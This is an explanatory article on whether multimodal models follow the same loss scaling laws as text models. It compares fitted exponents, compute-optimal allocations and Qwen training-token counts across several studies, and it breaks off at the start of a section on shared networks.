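# Whether multimodal models scale as text models do, and which capability forecasts depend on the answer

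## Scaling laws for text, and the question about multimodal models

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data, based on the model's size or the amount of data or computation used to train it. Researchers first fitted such laws to text-only language models, and developers used them to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on. Many models now also take images. Whether they follow similar laws is less settled, and forecasts of what they will be able to do depend on the answer.

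### The law for text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the correct token, the one that came next. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, so a lower loss means better predictions. At a loss of 2, the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 14 percent.

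In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the network design behind most current language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in each of model size, data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, in training), as long as no other resource ran short. Each doubling of the parameters cut loss by about 5%. They also gave the usual estimate of training compute, $C \approx 6ND$ for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens. Running a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

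Their formulas had no floor, although they noted that the curves must flatten before loss reaches zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added one. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because how a sentence will continue is uncertain. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss added by having only $N$ parameters, which remains even if the transformer is perfectly trained. $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss added by training on only $D$ tokens. The scaling exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how fast these two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. Loss can always be split into three such parts, so the substantive assumption is that the second depends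 only on $N$ and the third only on $D$, each as a power law.

Hoffmann and colleagues reported $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For their own model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these values give a size penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.163, for a loss of about 1.94. Doubling the tokens multiplies the data penalty by $2^{-0.28}$, or 0.82, and leaves the other terms unchanged, so the loss falls by 0.029, to 1.91. That is 1.5 percent of the total loss, but about 12 percent of the part that more parameters and data could remove.

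These coefficients need care. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the points in a published plot and fitted the formula again. They traced the discrepancy to two errors. The original fitting program averaged its error over runs where it should have summed it, and so stopped too early. The paper also rounded a data exponent of 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The refit changes the Chinchilla example noticeably:

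| | 2022 coefficients | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| $A$, $\alpha$ | 406.4, 0.34 | 482.0, 0.348 |
| $B$, $\beta$ | 410.7, 0.28 | 2,085.4, 0.366 |
| Size penalty for Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty for Chinchilla | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Fall in loss if tokens double | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Fall in loss if parameters double | 0.018 | 0.017 |

In the refit, doubling the text reduces loss by about two-fifths less than the original numbers imply. Two fits to nearly the same training runs can agree closely on an existing model's loss but disagree on how much the next doubling would reduce it, and forecasts depend on that reduction.

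The law also gives the compute-optimal allocation, the split of a fixed budget between parameters and tokens that minimizes loss. With $6ND$ fixed, 1 percent more tokens means 1 percent fewer parameters, so the best split is where the effects of these two changes on loss cancel: $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. For Chinchilla, the refit gives 0.028 on both sides. The 2022 coefficients give 0.028 on the left and 0.046 on the right, which would mean that Chinchilla was trained on far too few tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues found that those coefficients imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla was trained on 20.

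Two other methods in the 2022 paper had already supported a ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the difference to the earlier experiments' use of one learning-rate schedule for every training length, which made short runs look worse than necessary. They then tested their recommendation by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

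The 20-to-1 ratio minimises loss for a given training budget, which excludes the cost of running the model afterwards. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers now deliberately go far beyond this ratio because a small model trained for a long time is cheap to run.

### How a vision-language model takes in an image

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. The common design has three parts. A vision encoder, usually a network trained separately beforehand, cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. A small merger network combines neighbouring vectors and converts them to the format the language model uses for words. The language model, also called the decoder, then processes the sequence and predicts text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how, in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors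 enter the language model's context like the embedding (the vector) of any other token.

*Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how to count an image's tokens. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into patches 14 pixels wide, makes 256 patches. The merger combines each block of four patches into one token, which leaves 64 tokens, and two markers for the start and end of the image bring the total to 66.

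The number of tokens in an image therefore depends on how the model is designed. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) reports that the original Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels and compressed it to a fixed number of tokens, while later versions let the number vary with image size. The count also depends on patch width. *VTCBench* (2025) gives formulas under which an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in its successor. Image tokens are also treated differently from text tokens in training. Wang and colleagues counted both in their total but scored the model only on the text, so a large share of $D$ may be tokens the model never has to predict.

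*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of joining the modalities. In late fusion, separate components process the image and the text before deeper layers combine them. Developers usually build such a model by connecting a pretrained vision encoder to a pretrained language model. In early fusion, a single network processes raw image patches and text tokens from the first layer, and almost the only image-specific part is a linear layer that turns each patch into a vector. A native multimodal model is one trained from scratch on all its modalities together. It can use either design, and Shukor and colleagues trained both kinds this way.

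Usage of "early fusion" varies a good deal, so you can't tell from the label alone whether a model has an encoder. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classes Qwen-VL, which has a separate encoder, as early fusion, and keeps "late fusion" for models in which the image features enter at intermediate layers of the decoder. Alibaba's Qwen team describes the training of Qwen3.5 as early fusion on its model card, yet *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), which builds on Qwen3.5, describes Qwen3.5 as having a vision encoder.

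### Captions, questions and interleaved documents

Three kinds of image-text data make up much of the training material. Caption data pairs an image with a description. *Caption First, VQA Second* (Zou, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph captioned "A Shiba Inu dog running along the grassland." Visual question answering (VQA) data pairs an image with a question and its answer. For the same photograph, the question is which animal is running on the grassland, and the answer is "Dog." Here the caption contains the answer and also names the breed, but other questions could ask about details that a caption leaves out.

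Interleaved data keeps text and images in the order they appear in a document. A web page on repotting a plant might have a paragraph on choosing a pot, a photograph of tangled roots, a paragraph on trimming them and a second photograph of the result. The text may describe a picture, depend on it, add to it or ignore it. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes scoring interleaved documents for how relevant the images are to the text and whether each contributes something the other lacks, because much of the available material has no meaningful link between the two.

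Real mixtures contain all of this and plain text. Shukor and colleagues' standard mixture was 45 percent captions, 45 percent interleaved documents and 10 percent text. The Qwen models' training data also includes scanned documents, video, screenshots with recorded actions, and tasks that require locating an object.

### The Qwen token counts

Zou and colleagues compare three generations of text and vision-language models that Qwen published in parallel. Training tokens rose from 7 to 18 to 36 trillion for the text models. For the vision-language models, they rose from 1.4 to 4.1 trillion and then fell to 2.2 trillion, although the last of these models is the strongest. Zou and colleagues infer that token count alone does not fully explain how multimodal models improve, and propose that the real driver is knowledge density, the amount of distinct content per training sample.

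The developers' own reports support these numbers. For the text models, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) report 7 trillion training tokens in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports 18 trillion, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports 36 trillion. For the multimodal models, Wang and colleagues describe two training stages for Qwen2-VL of 600 and 800 billion tokens, a total of 1.4 trillion, although the Qwen2.5-VL report gives 1.2 trillion. Qwen2.5-VL had three stages of 1.5, 2 and 0.6 trillion tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists four stages of 67 billion, about 1 trillion, about 1 trillion and 100 billion tokens.

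The same reports also show why the comparison settles little. Each vision-language model starts from the finished text model of its own generation, so Qwen3-VL's language model had read 36 trillion tokens before it met an image. The law for text has a single place for tokens, $D$, and counts them from an untrained network. Neither the 2.2 trillion nor the sum of the two figures is the $D$ of that formula. If one adds them anyway, the total rises in every generation:

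| Generation | Text tokens | Vision-language tokens | Vision-language tokens that trained the language model | Text plus vision-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 7T | 1.4T | 0.8T | 8.4T |
| Qwen2.5 | 18T | 4.1T | 2.6T | 22.1T |
| Qwen3 | 36T | 2.2T | 2.1T | 38.2T |

The fourth column corrects for another distortion by counting only the tokens that changed the language model's parameters. Qwen2.5-VL's first 1.5 trillion tokens trained only the vision encoder, which the developers had built from scratch. For Qwen3-VL, they started with an existing encoder, SigLIP-2, whose earlier training is not included in the 2.2 trillion tokens. With this correction, the decline in training tokens from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL is about a fifth instead of nearly half.

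Even that decline of a fifth may be an artefact of patch size. Qwen3-VL uses 784 tokens for an image that Qwen2.5-VL represents with 1,024, so if its 2.1 trillion training tokens were all image tokens, they would cover as many pixels as 2.7 trillion Qwen2.5-VL tokens. The true correction is smaller because both training mixtures contain text, but it could still remove much of the decline.

Between the two models, the developers also rewrote captions with a specialised model, searched the data for under-represented concepts and filled the gaps, fed image features into several layers of the language model, and put more compute into post-training. Comparing three models that differ in all these respects cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

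The text series also does not clearly show that more tokens drive progress. Qwen2.5-VL transcribed trillions of Qwen3's tokens from PDF-like documents, and earlier Qwen models generated trillions more. Yang and colleagues also tried a looser quality filter, which gave them 12 trillion tokens instead of 7 trillion, and saw no significant improvement. Lower quality may have cancelled the benefit of volume, or the benefit may have been too small to notice. The refitted text law predicts that going from 7 to 12 trillion tokens reduces loss by less than 0.01, though it was fitted to different data and may not hold here.

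Later releases will not extend the comparison. Alibaba (2026) describes Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, as natively multimodal and trained on "trillions of vision-language tokens," but gives no exact count. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported the November 2026 release of Qwen3.5's successor, Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters and built-in vision. The smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B also takes multimodal input. Alibaba opened its weights in December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

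### What an analogous principle could mean

The claim that multimodal models scale "as text models do" can mean that a scaling law of the same form fits them, that the same quantity drives their progress, or that the law is equally useful for predicting what they can do. One of these can be true without the others, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Kaplan and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that their joint equation for model size and data might also fit generative models of other kinds of data. Shukor and colleagues used the later formula, $E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, where $D$ is the total number of multimodal tokens, and report exponents in the range found for text models. Such a fit describes what happens when a developer uses more data from a fixed mixture, but not what happens when the mixture changes.

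For text, the number of tokens is a tolerably good measure of how much there is to learn. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web pages and on computer code, and found that parameters and tokens should still grow at nearly equal rates as compute increases. But Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters changed with the quality of the text. Token count is a less reliable measure for image-text data. The same photograph can come with a one-word answer or a detailed paragraph, and changing the patch width changes the token count but not the picture. If loss actually depends on the knowledge in the data, or on the variety of tasks it poses, it could still follow a smooth curve in the token count $D$ as long as developers keep the data mixture constant. The curve would then mislead anyone who used it to estimate the value of a different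 mixture.

Forecasters rarely care about loss except as a guide to what a model can do. Among text models, Chinchilla used compute better than Gopher and also scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points higher than Gopher. Loss is a less reliable guide for vision-language models because it averages over many words that can be predicted without the picture. In a caption about a Shiba Inu, for example, a model that has just produced "Shiba" can supply "Inu" from language alone. Loss can therefore fall because the model has become better at predicting text, with little improvement in what it can make out in an image.

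A forecast's assumptions depend on its method. Extrapolating loss to larger models trained on the same data mixture requires assuming only that the scaling law has the right form. Estimating how much more progress the remaining image-text pairs will allow also requires assuming that tokens are the right unit for measuring data. Predicting a future model's score on a visual exam requires a stable relation between loss and that score, which even a close fit of loss to model size and tokens does not establish.

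## How loss falls with model size and data when images are included

Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that their equation would fit other kinds of data, and the first test came within a year. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) describes how Henighan and colleagues, including Kaplan, found similar scaling in models of images, video, and images paired with text in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). Later studies fitted the law to models that learn from images and text together, and asked whether these models need the same split of compute between parameters and tokens as text models do.

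### From an IsoFLOP profile to a compute-optimal allocation

An IsoFLOP profile shows the final loss of models of different sizes trained with the same amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues made profiles for nine budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. At a fixed budget $C$, a model with $N$ parameters trains on $D = C/6N$ tokens. With $10^{21}$ FLOPs, a model with 0.5 billion parameters trains on 333 billion tokens, one with 2.8 billion on 60 billion, and one with 16 billion on 10 billion. The 2024 refit of the text law predicts losses of 2.40, 2.31 and 2.40 for these three models. The smallest has too few parameters to make good use of its data, and the largest trains on too little data, so the profile is U-shaped, with the best model size at the bottom.

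To find the bottom, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola to each profile. This gave them one best model size per budget. They then fitted a power law through the nine results:

$$N_{opt} \propto C^{a}, \qquad D_{opt} \propto C^{b}$$

Compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the exponents for parameters ($a$) and tokens ($b$) should add up to 1. The fitted values are $a = 0.49$ and $b = 0.51$, so ten times as much compute calls for about 3.1 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens.

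A fitted loss formula leads to the same kind of result without any parabolas. At the best split, $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, which means that $N^{\alpha}$ grows in proportion to $D^{\beta}$. Substituting $D = C/6N$ gives

$$a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad b = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

More of the extra compute goes to the resource with the smaller exponent, because its penalty shrinks more slowly. Under this allocation, both penalties fall as $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, and so does their sum, the reducible loss above the floor $E$.

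The valleys are shallow, which limits how precisely anyone can measure $a$ and $b$. In the example above, doubling or halving the best model size raises the loss by only 0.015, or 0.6 percent. Khandelwal and colleagues saw the loss vary by almost half that much, just under 0.3 percent, when the same model was trained again with a different random seed. This makes it easier to estimate the lowest loss for a budget than the model size that achieves it. The budgets in Hoffmann and colleagues' profiles span a factor of 500. If the estimate of the best size at one end were wrong by a factor of two, a line drawn between the two ends would misstate $a$ by 0.11. Using all nine budgets reduces the error, but small differences in $a$ between studies are still hard to interpret.

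### Predicting text that accompanies images

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models with several designs and training mixtures. Their main series are early-fusion models with 0.3 to 3.4 billion parameters, trained on up to 400 billion tokens. They measured loss separately on held-out captions, interleaved documents and plain text. In all three cases, the model predicts only text and uses any image patches as context, so caption loss is the same kind of quantity as ordinary text loss, although $D$ also counts the image patches.

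Fitting the loss formula separately to plain text, captions and interleaved documents gave nearly the same exponents. For the three kinds of data, $\alpha$ was 0.308, 0.311 and 0.297 respectively, and $\beta$ was about 0.338 for each. The best model size for a compute budget $C$ grew as $C^{0.52}$ or $C^{0.53}$, close to the equal growth of model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for text.

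Shukor and colleagues also fitted a simpler curve, without a floor, to the lowest loss at each level of compute. Averaged over the three kinds of data, loss fell as $C^{-0.049}$, compared with $C^{-0.048}$ for GPT-3, OpenAI's text model from 2020. At these rates, ten times more compute lowers the multimodal loss by 10.7 percent and GPT-3's by 10.5 percent. The three kinds of data differ more from one another, with the same increase in compute lowering loss by 13 percent on captions, 10 percent on interleaved documents and 9 percent on plain text.

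Captions seem to scale better than text in these numbers. Shukor and colleagues suggest that text lagged because it made up only 10 percent of the training mixture, but a simpler explanation, based on their own formula with a floor, may be that text has a higher floor. By that formula, ten times more compute removes about 31 percent of the reducible loss on each of the three kinds of data, while the floor is 2.22 for plain text and 1.57 for captions. If the floor makes up a larger share of the text loss, the same proportional cut in the reducible loss lowers the total by a smaller percentage.

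Reducible loss is also a better basis for comparison with text-only models. The slope of a curve fitted without a loss floor depends on how much of the loss is reducible over the range of compute studied, so the similarity of the two slopes, 0.049 and 0.048, could be partly coincidence. The 2022 coefficients for text models imply that ten times more compute removes 30 percent of the reducible loss, and the 2024 refit implies 34 percent. The multimodal figure, 31 percent, is between the two.

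The individual exponents are reported to three decimal places but are much less certain than that. When Shukor and colleagues refitted the law to 100 random resamples of their runs, $\alpha$ averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and $\beta$ averaged 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.03. They attribute the greater uncertainty in $\alpha$ to having trained far fewer model sizes than token counts. They also argue that the best multimodal model for a given budget is larger than the best text model, because their $a$ is 0.526 and Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula gives 0.46. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation of $a$, which was 0.09. In any case, $a$ describes how fast the best size grows with the budget, not how large it is.

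Changing the mixture had little effect on the exponents. Shukor and colleagues trained 76 models on each of four mixtures, with captions making up 20 to 45 percent of each mixture. The estimates of $\alpha$ ranged from 0.25 to 0.33, which is within the resampling noise. The value of $a$ was around 0.52 for the two mixtures with more captions and just under 0.6 for the other two, so captions may shift the balance slightly towards tokens.

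Model design mattered more. Loss fell with compute at almost the same rate in late-fusion models as in early-fusion ones, but the best decoder size for late fusion grew as $C^{0.64}$. The researchers also trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and counted only these active parameters in $N$. For these models $\alpha$ was 0.71 and $a$ only 0.36, so most extra compute should go to tokens.

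The mixture-of-experts fit also has a higher floor, 2.16 against 1.90 for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The true floor can't differ between the two, because the loss of an ideal predictor depends on the data and not on the network. A high floor with a steep exponent can give much the same curve as a low floor with a gentle one, and a handful of model sizes may not be enough to tell them apart. The fitted floor, $E$, is therefore better treated as a parameter that helps the curve match the runs than as a measurement of how predictable the text is.

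### Separate allocations for text and multimodal data

Wu, Wu and colleagues, in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (July 2026), used IsoFLOP profiles to estimate the best split of compute between model size and data, separately for text and for multimodal data. They checked the results with a second method from Hoffmann and colleagues, which uses the lowest loss that any training run reaches at each level of compute. Their models are mixture-of-experts networks with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters and no vision encoder. As in Shukor and colleagues' study, only text tokens count towards the loss.

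For the text loss, the best model size grew as roughly $C^{0.65}$ and the best number of tokens as $C^{0.35}$, with similar exponents for every data mixture. For the multimodal loss, the paper's July abstract called the allocation "highly sensitive" to the data mixture, but the revised October version reports that the model-size exponent "decreases modestly" from 0.686 to 0.622 as the proportion of multimodal tokens rises.

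The revised wording describes the numbers better. With ten times more compute, an exponent of 0.686 implies a model 4.9 times as large, and 0.622 implies one 4.2 times as large. The text exponent falls between the two and implies 4.5. With a thousand times more compute, the two multimodal exponents would imply models 114 and 73 times as large, so the shift could matter to a developer extrapolating far from small experiments. The shift is in the same direction as in Shukor and colleagues' mixtures, where more captions went with a somewhat greater need for tokens.

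The text exponent of 0.65 is a larger puzzle. It is 0.16 higher than Hoffmann and colleagues' IsoFLOP estimate for text, a gap more than twice the shift Wu and colleagues found when they changed the mixture. Shukor and colleagues' exponent for mixture-of-experts models, 0.36, is instead lower than that estimate. Several differences between the Wu and Shukor studies could explain the disagreement. Wu and colleagues activated 8 of 128 experts for each token, while Shukor and colleagues activated one of eight. Wu and colleagues also held the learning rate steady after a warm-up, while Shukor and colleagues lowered it at the end of each run. Learning-rate schedules also partly explain why Kaplan and colleagues' advice differed from Hoffmann and colleagues'. Neither study isolates the effects of these choices, so comparing text with multimodal data is much safer within one study than across two.

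### Predicting the image itself

Some native multimodal models also generate images, so their developers need a loss that scores the images. In October 2026, Khandelwal and colleagues reported a scaling law fitted to 268 training runs of mixture-of-experts models with 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters. The law has separate exponents for text, vision and audio. It also has terms for repeated data and for interactions between modalities, which drop out when a model trains on a single modality and sees the data only once.

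The models predict images much as they predict text. A tokenizer converts each image into a sequence of codes from a vocabulary of about 131,000, and the model predicts each code from those before it. The image comes before its caption in half of the vision data and after it in the other half, so the vision loss includes both image codes and caption words. The fitted floor is 5.67 for vision loss and 1.91 for text loss. At those floors, a model typically assigns the correct token a probability of 0.3 percent in the vision data and 15 percent in text. Many different codes could plausibly come next in an image, so a high vision loss does not by itself indicate a poor model.

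Text had $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of 0.34, while vision had 0.50 and 0.51. By these exponents, ten times more compute removes 32 percent of the reducible text loss and 44 percent of the reducible vision loss. Because the two exponents are nearly equal for both text and vision, parameters and tokens should grow equally. Audio had an $\alpha$ of 0.32 and a $\beta$ of 0.52, so its best model size grows faster with compute, as $C^{0.62}$.

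These allocations are less exact for two reasons. The paper's main table gives the vision $\alpha$ as 0.50, but its appendix gives 0.568 for the fit to all runs. With the second value, $a$ for vision would be 0.47 instead of 0.50, which is still close to balanced. Khandelwal and colleagues also count every parameter in $N$, including those idle for a given token. The active share falls from 57 percent in their smallest model to 31 percent in their largest, so compute does not grow in proportion to $N$, although the formula for $a$ assumes it does.

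Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) had reached a different conclusion about vision in March, in *Beyond Language Modeling*. Their models predict text in the usual way but learn images through flow matching, a form of diffusion training. A frozen, pretrained vision encoder turns each image into vectors, which the training program blends with random noise. The model then predicts the direction from the noise to the clean vectors, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction.

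Tong and colleagues used IsoFLOP profiles of dense models to estimate $a = 0.47$ and $b = 0.53$ for language, in line with the usual text result, but $a = 0.37$ and $b = 0.63$ for vision. With ten times more compute, the optimal number of tokens would then grow by a factor of 3.4 for text and 4.3 for vision. The optimal number of parameters would grow by a factor of 3.0 for language but only 2.3 for vision, yet a single model has to serve both. They calculate that the ratio of vision tokens to text tokens that a model needs grows as $N^{0.57}$, so it would be 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and 51 times higher at 1 trillion.

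With mixture-of-experts models, the difference shrank. The token exponent rose to 0.59 for language and stayed almost the same for vision, at 0.64. By the same calculation, the ratio grows roughly as $N^{0.34}$, so it is only about five times higher at 100 billion active parameters than at 1 billion.

### Why the vision results disagree

Khandelwal and colleagues find that vision and text need about the same balance of parameters and tokens, while Tong and colleagues call vision "significantly more data-hungry". Part of the disagreement disappears when similar architectures are compared. Tong and colleagues' token exponent is 0.10 higher for vision than for language in dense models, but only 0.05 higher in mixture-of-experts models, the only type Khandelwal and colleagues trained. Khandelwal and colleagues' difference is zero by their main table and about 0.03 by the value of $\alpha$ in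 their appendix. The IsoFLOP valleys are so shallow that differences of 0.05 and 0.03 are hard to distinguish.

The vision exponents still differ in size, with tokens growing as $C^{0.50}$ in one study and $C^{0.64}$ in the other. One likely reason is that the studies use different losses. When a model predicts image codes, its loss depends only on the probability it gives to the exact code, so favouring a code that would look almost the same doesn't help. Squared error, by contrast, is smaller the closer the prediction comes. The two losses have no common unit and need not fall at the same rate. The prediction target also matters within Khandelwal and colleagues' vision data. When they refitted the vision terms separately for caption words and for image codes, the estimated effect of text training changed from helpful to harmful.

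The tokenizer could also contribute, though not merely by producing more or fewer tokens. Suppose one tokenizer turns every image into $k$ times as many tokens as another. The data penalty becomes

$$\frac{B}{(kD)^{\beta}} = \frac{B k^{-\beta}}{D^{\beta}}$$

so the coefficient changes but $\beta$ does not, and neither do $a$ and $b$. To change the exponents, a tokenizer has to change what there is to learn. Khandelwal and colleagues took their codes from Emu3.5, a model that generates images, so the codes have to preserve enough detail to redraw the picture. Tong and colleagues used SigLIP 2, an encoder trained with language supervision. They note that encoders of this kind can still lag behind in fine-grained reconstruction. A model that has to predict fine texture may well learn at a different rate from one that predicts mostly what a scene contains, but neither study tested this directly.

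The exponents are also unstable when the range of model sizes is narrow. When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted their law using only their smallest two, three, four or five model sizes, the vision $\alpha$ was 0.33, 1.10, 0.83 and 0.56 respectively. In SODA, an earlier study of dense audio models that they cite, the best model size grew with compute as $C^{0.37}$. In their own audio results it grew as $C^{0.62}$, which reverses the advice on whether to favour parameters or tokens.

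The table collects the exponents. A dash means that the estimate came from IsoFLOP profiles, which do not give $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately.

| Study | What the loss scores | Model type | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $a$ (parameters) | $b$ (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Text, IsoFLOP | Dense | – | – | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Text, fitted formula | Dense | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
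| Shukor and colleagues | Plain text | Dense | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Shukor and colleagues | Caption text | Dense | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Shukor and colleagues | Text in interleaved documents | Dense | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Shukor and colleagues | Average of the three | Experts, active parameters | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Wu and colleagues | Plain text | Experts, active parameters | – | – | about 0.65 | about 0.35 |
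| Wu and colleagues | Text in multimodal data | Experts, active parameters | – | – | 0.69 to 0.62 | 0.31 to 0.38 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Text | Experts, all parameters | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Image codes and captions | Experts, all parameters | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Audio codes and transcripts | Experts, all parameters | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
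| Tong and colleagues | Text | Dense | – | – | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Tong and colleagues | Image vectors, squared error | Dense | – | – | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues | Text | Experts, active parameters | – | – | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Tong and colleagues | Image vectors, squared error | Experts, active parameters | – | – | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Rows from the same study and model type can be compared because the researchers kept most other choices the same. Across studies, only the dense models that predict text can soundly be compared. In Hoffmann et al., Shukor et al. and Tong et al., these models all have values of $a$ between 0.46 and 0.53, whether or not the text accompanies images. The rows for mixture-of-experts models differ in how many experts are activated and which parameters are counted, so their text exponents range from 0.36 to 0.65. The rows for image codes and image vectors have no counterpart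 in another study. Khandelwal et al. list their vision result beside Shukor et al.'s average in a table and label both "vision", but Shukor et al.'s models never predict an image.

The relevant evidence for vision-language models, which produce only text, comes from Shukor and colleagues and from Wu and colleagues. The dispute over whether vision needs a lot of data concerns models that also learn to generate images.

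### How far the form of the law carries over

A formula with five adjustable numbers can fit past runs well and still be wrong about larger ones, so predictions for models left out of the fit are stronger evidence. Shukor and colleagues used runs of up to about 4 billion parameters to predict the loss of models with 8 billion, with an average error of 0.55 percent. Khandelwal and colleagues predicted the losses of a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens, about 1.5 times the size of the largest model in their fit. Their predictions were off by 0.1 percent for vision, 2.1 percent for audio and 2.5 percent for text.

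Percentages of total loss make these predictions look more accurate than they are, because much of the loss is a floor that more training can't remove and that hardly needs predicting. The text prediction was too high by 0.061, or about 12 percent of the model's reducible text loss of about 0.52. The vision error was under 1 percent of reducible loss. These results are respectable for a single extrapolation, but the text error is more than a third of the improvement that ten times more compute would bring.

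The runs also leave some doubt about whether the loss has a floor. Shukor and colleagues describe the same experiments with both a power law without a floor and a formula with one. At $10^{22}$ FLOPs, near the top of their range, the power law puts the average loss at 2.45. If both curves start from that point, a hundred times more compute lowers the loss to 1.95 under the power law and 2.17 under the formula with a floor. At about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, nearly three times the compute used to train Chinchilla, the power law drops below the fitted floor of 1.90, which the other formula does not allow. The multimodal studies have not trained models large enough to measure where any floor lies.

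Within those limits, when a model is trained from the start on a fixed mixture of images and text, its text loss falls with parameters and tokens in the same form as a text-only model's, and the exponents differ by no more than the measurement uncertainty. Image loss also follows smooth curves, but its exponents depend on how the model represents images.

All of these fits use models trained from scratch, whereas the Qwen vision-language models up to Qwen3-VL started from a trained language model. Applying the formula to such models requires an estimate of how much the earlier training on text helps when the model starts to learn from images.

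## What tokens of one kind do for another

Shukor and colleagues counted image patches and words in a single data term. This works while the mixture stays fixed, because the coefficient $B$ absorbs any constant exchange rate between the two. Comparing different mixtures requires knowing the rate. One way to express it is effective data, the amount of fresh data of one kind that would lower loss as much as the actual mixture does. If 100 billion text tokens and 20 billion image tokens give the same text loss as 110 billion text tokens alone, each image token was worth half a text token. An image token can also have negative value, because both kinds of data adjust the same parameters.

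### A law for two kinds of data

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, made an early attempt to measure such effects. They ran over 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, images, captioned images and speech, all converted to tokens. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens in total, drawn from two kinds of data, their formula amounts to

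$$L_{\text{both}} = \frac{L_1+L_2}{2} + \left(\frac{A'}{N^{\alpha'}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta'}}\right) - C$$

$L_1$ and $L_2$ are the losses of two separate models, each trained on one kind of data. $C$ is the most that training on both kinds can reduce the loss, and the terms in brackets are the loss added by competition between them, which shrinks as the model and its data grow. A small model therefore does worse on the combination than two separate models would, but a large enough one does better. The values are fitted separately for each pair of kinds. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where the reduction equals the added loss the competition barrier. For speech and text, they predicted that the way to cross it with the least compute was to train a model with 28 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, which crossed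 the barrier. They did not run this test with images.

The formula predicts only the average loss, so a developer can't use it to determine whether images help text or text helps images. Each mixture was half one kind of token and half the other, so the formula also can't predict what happens when text makes up 90 percent of the data.

### Sharing the network

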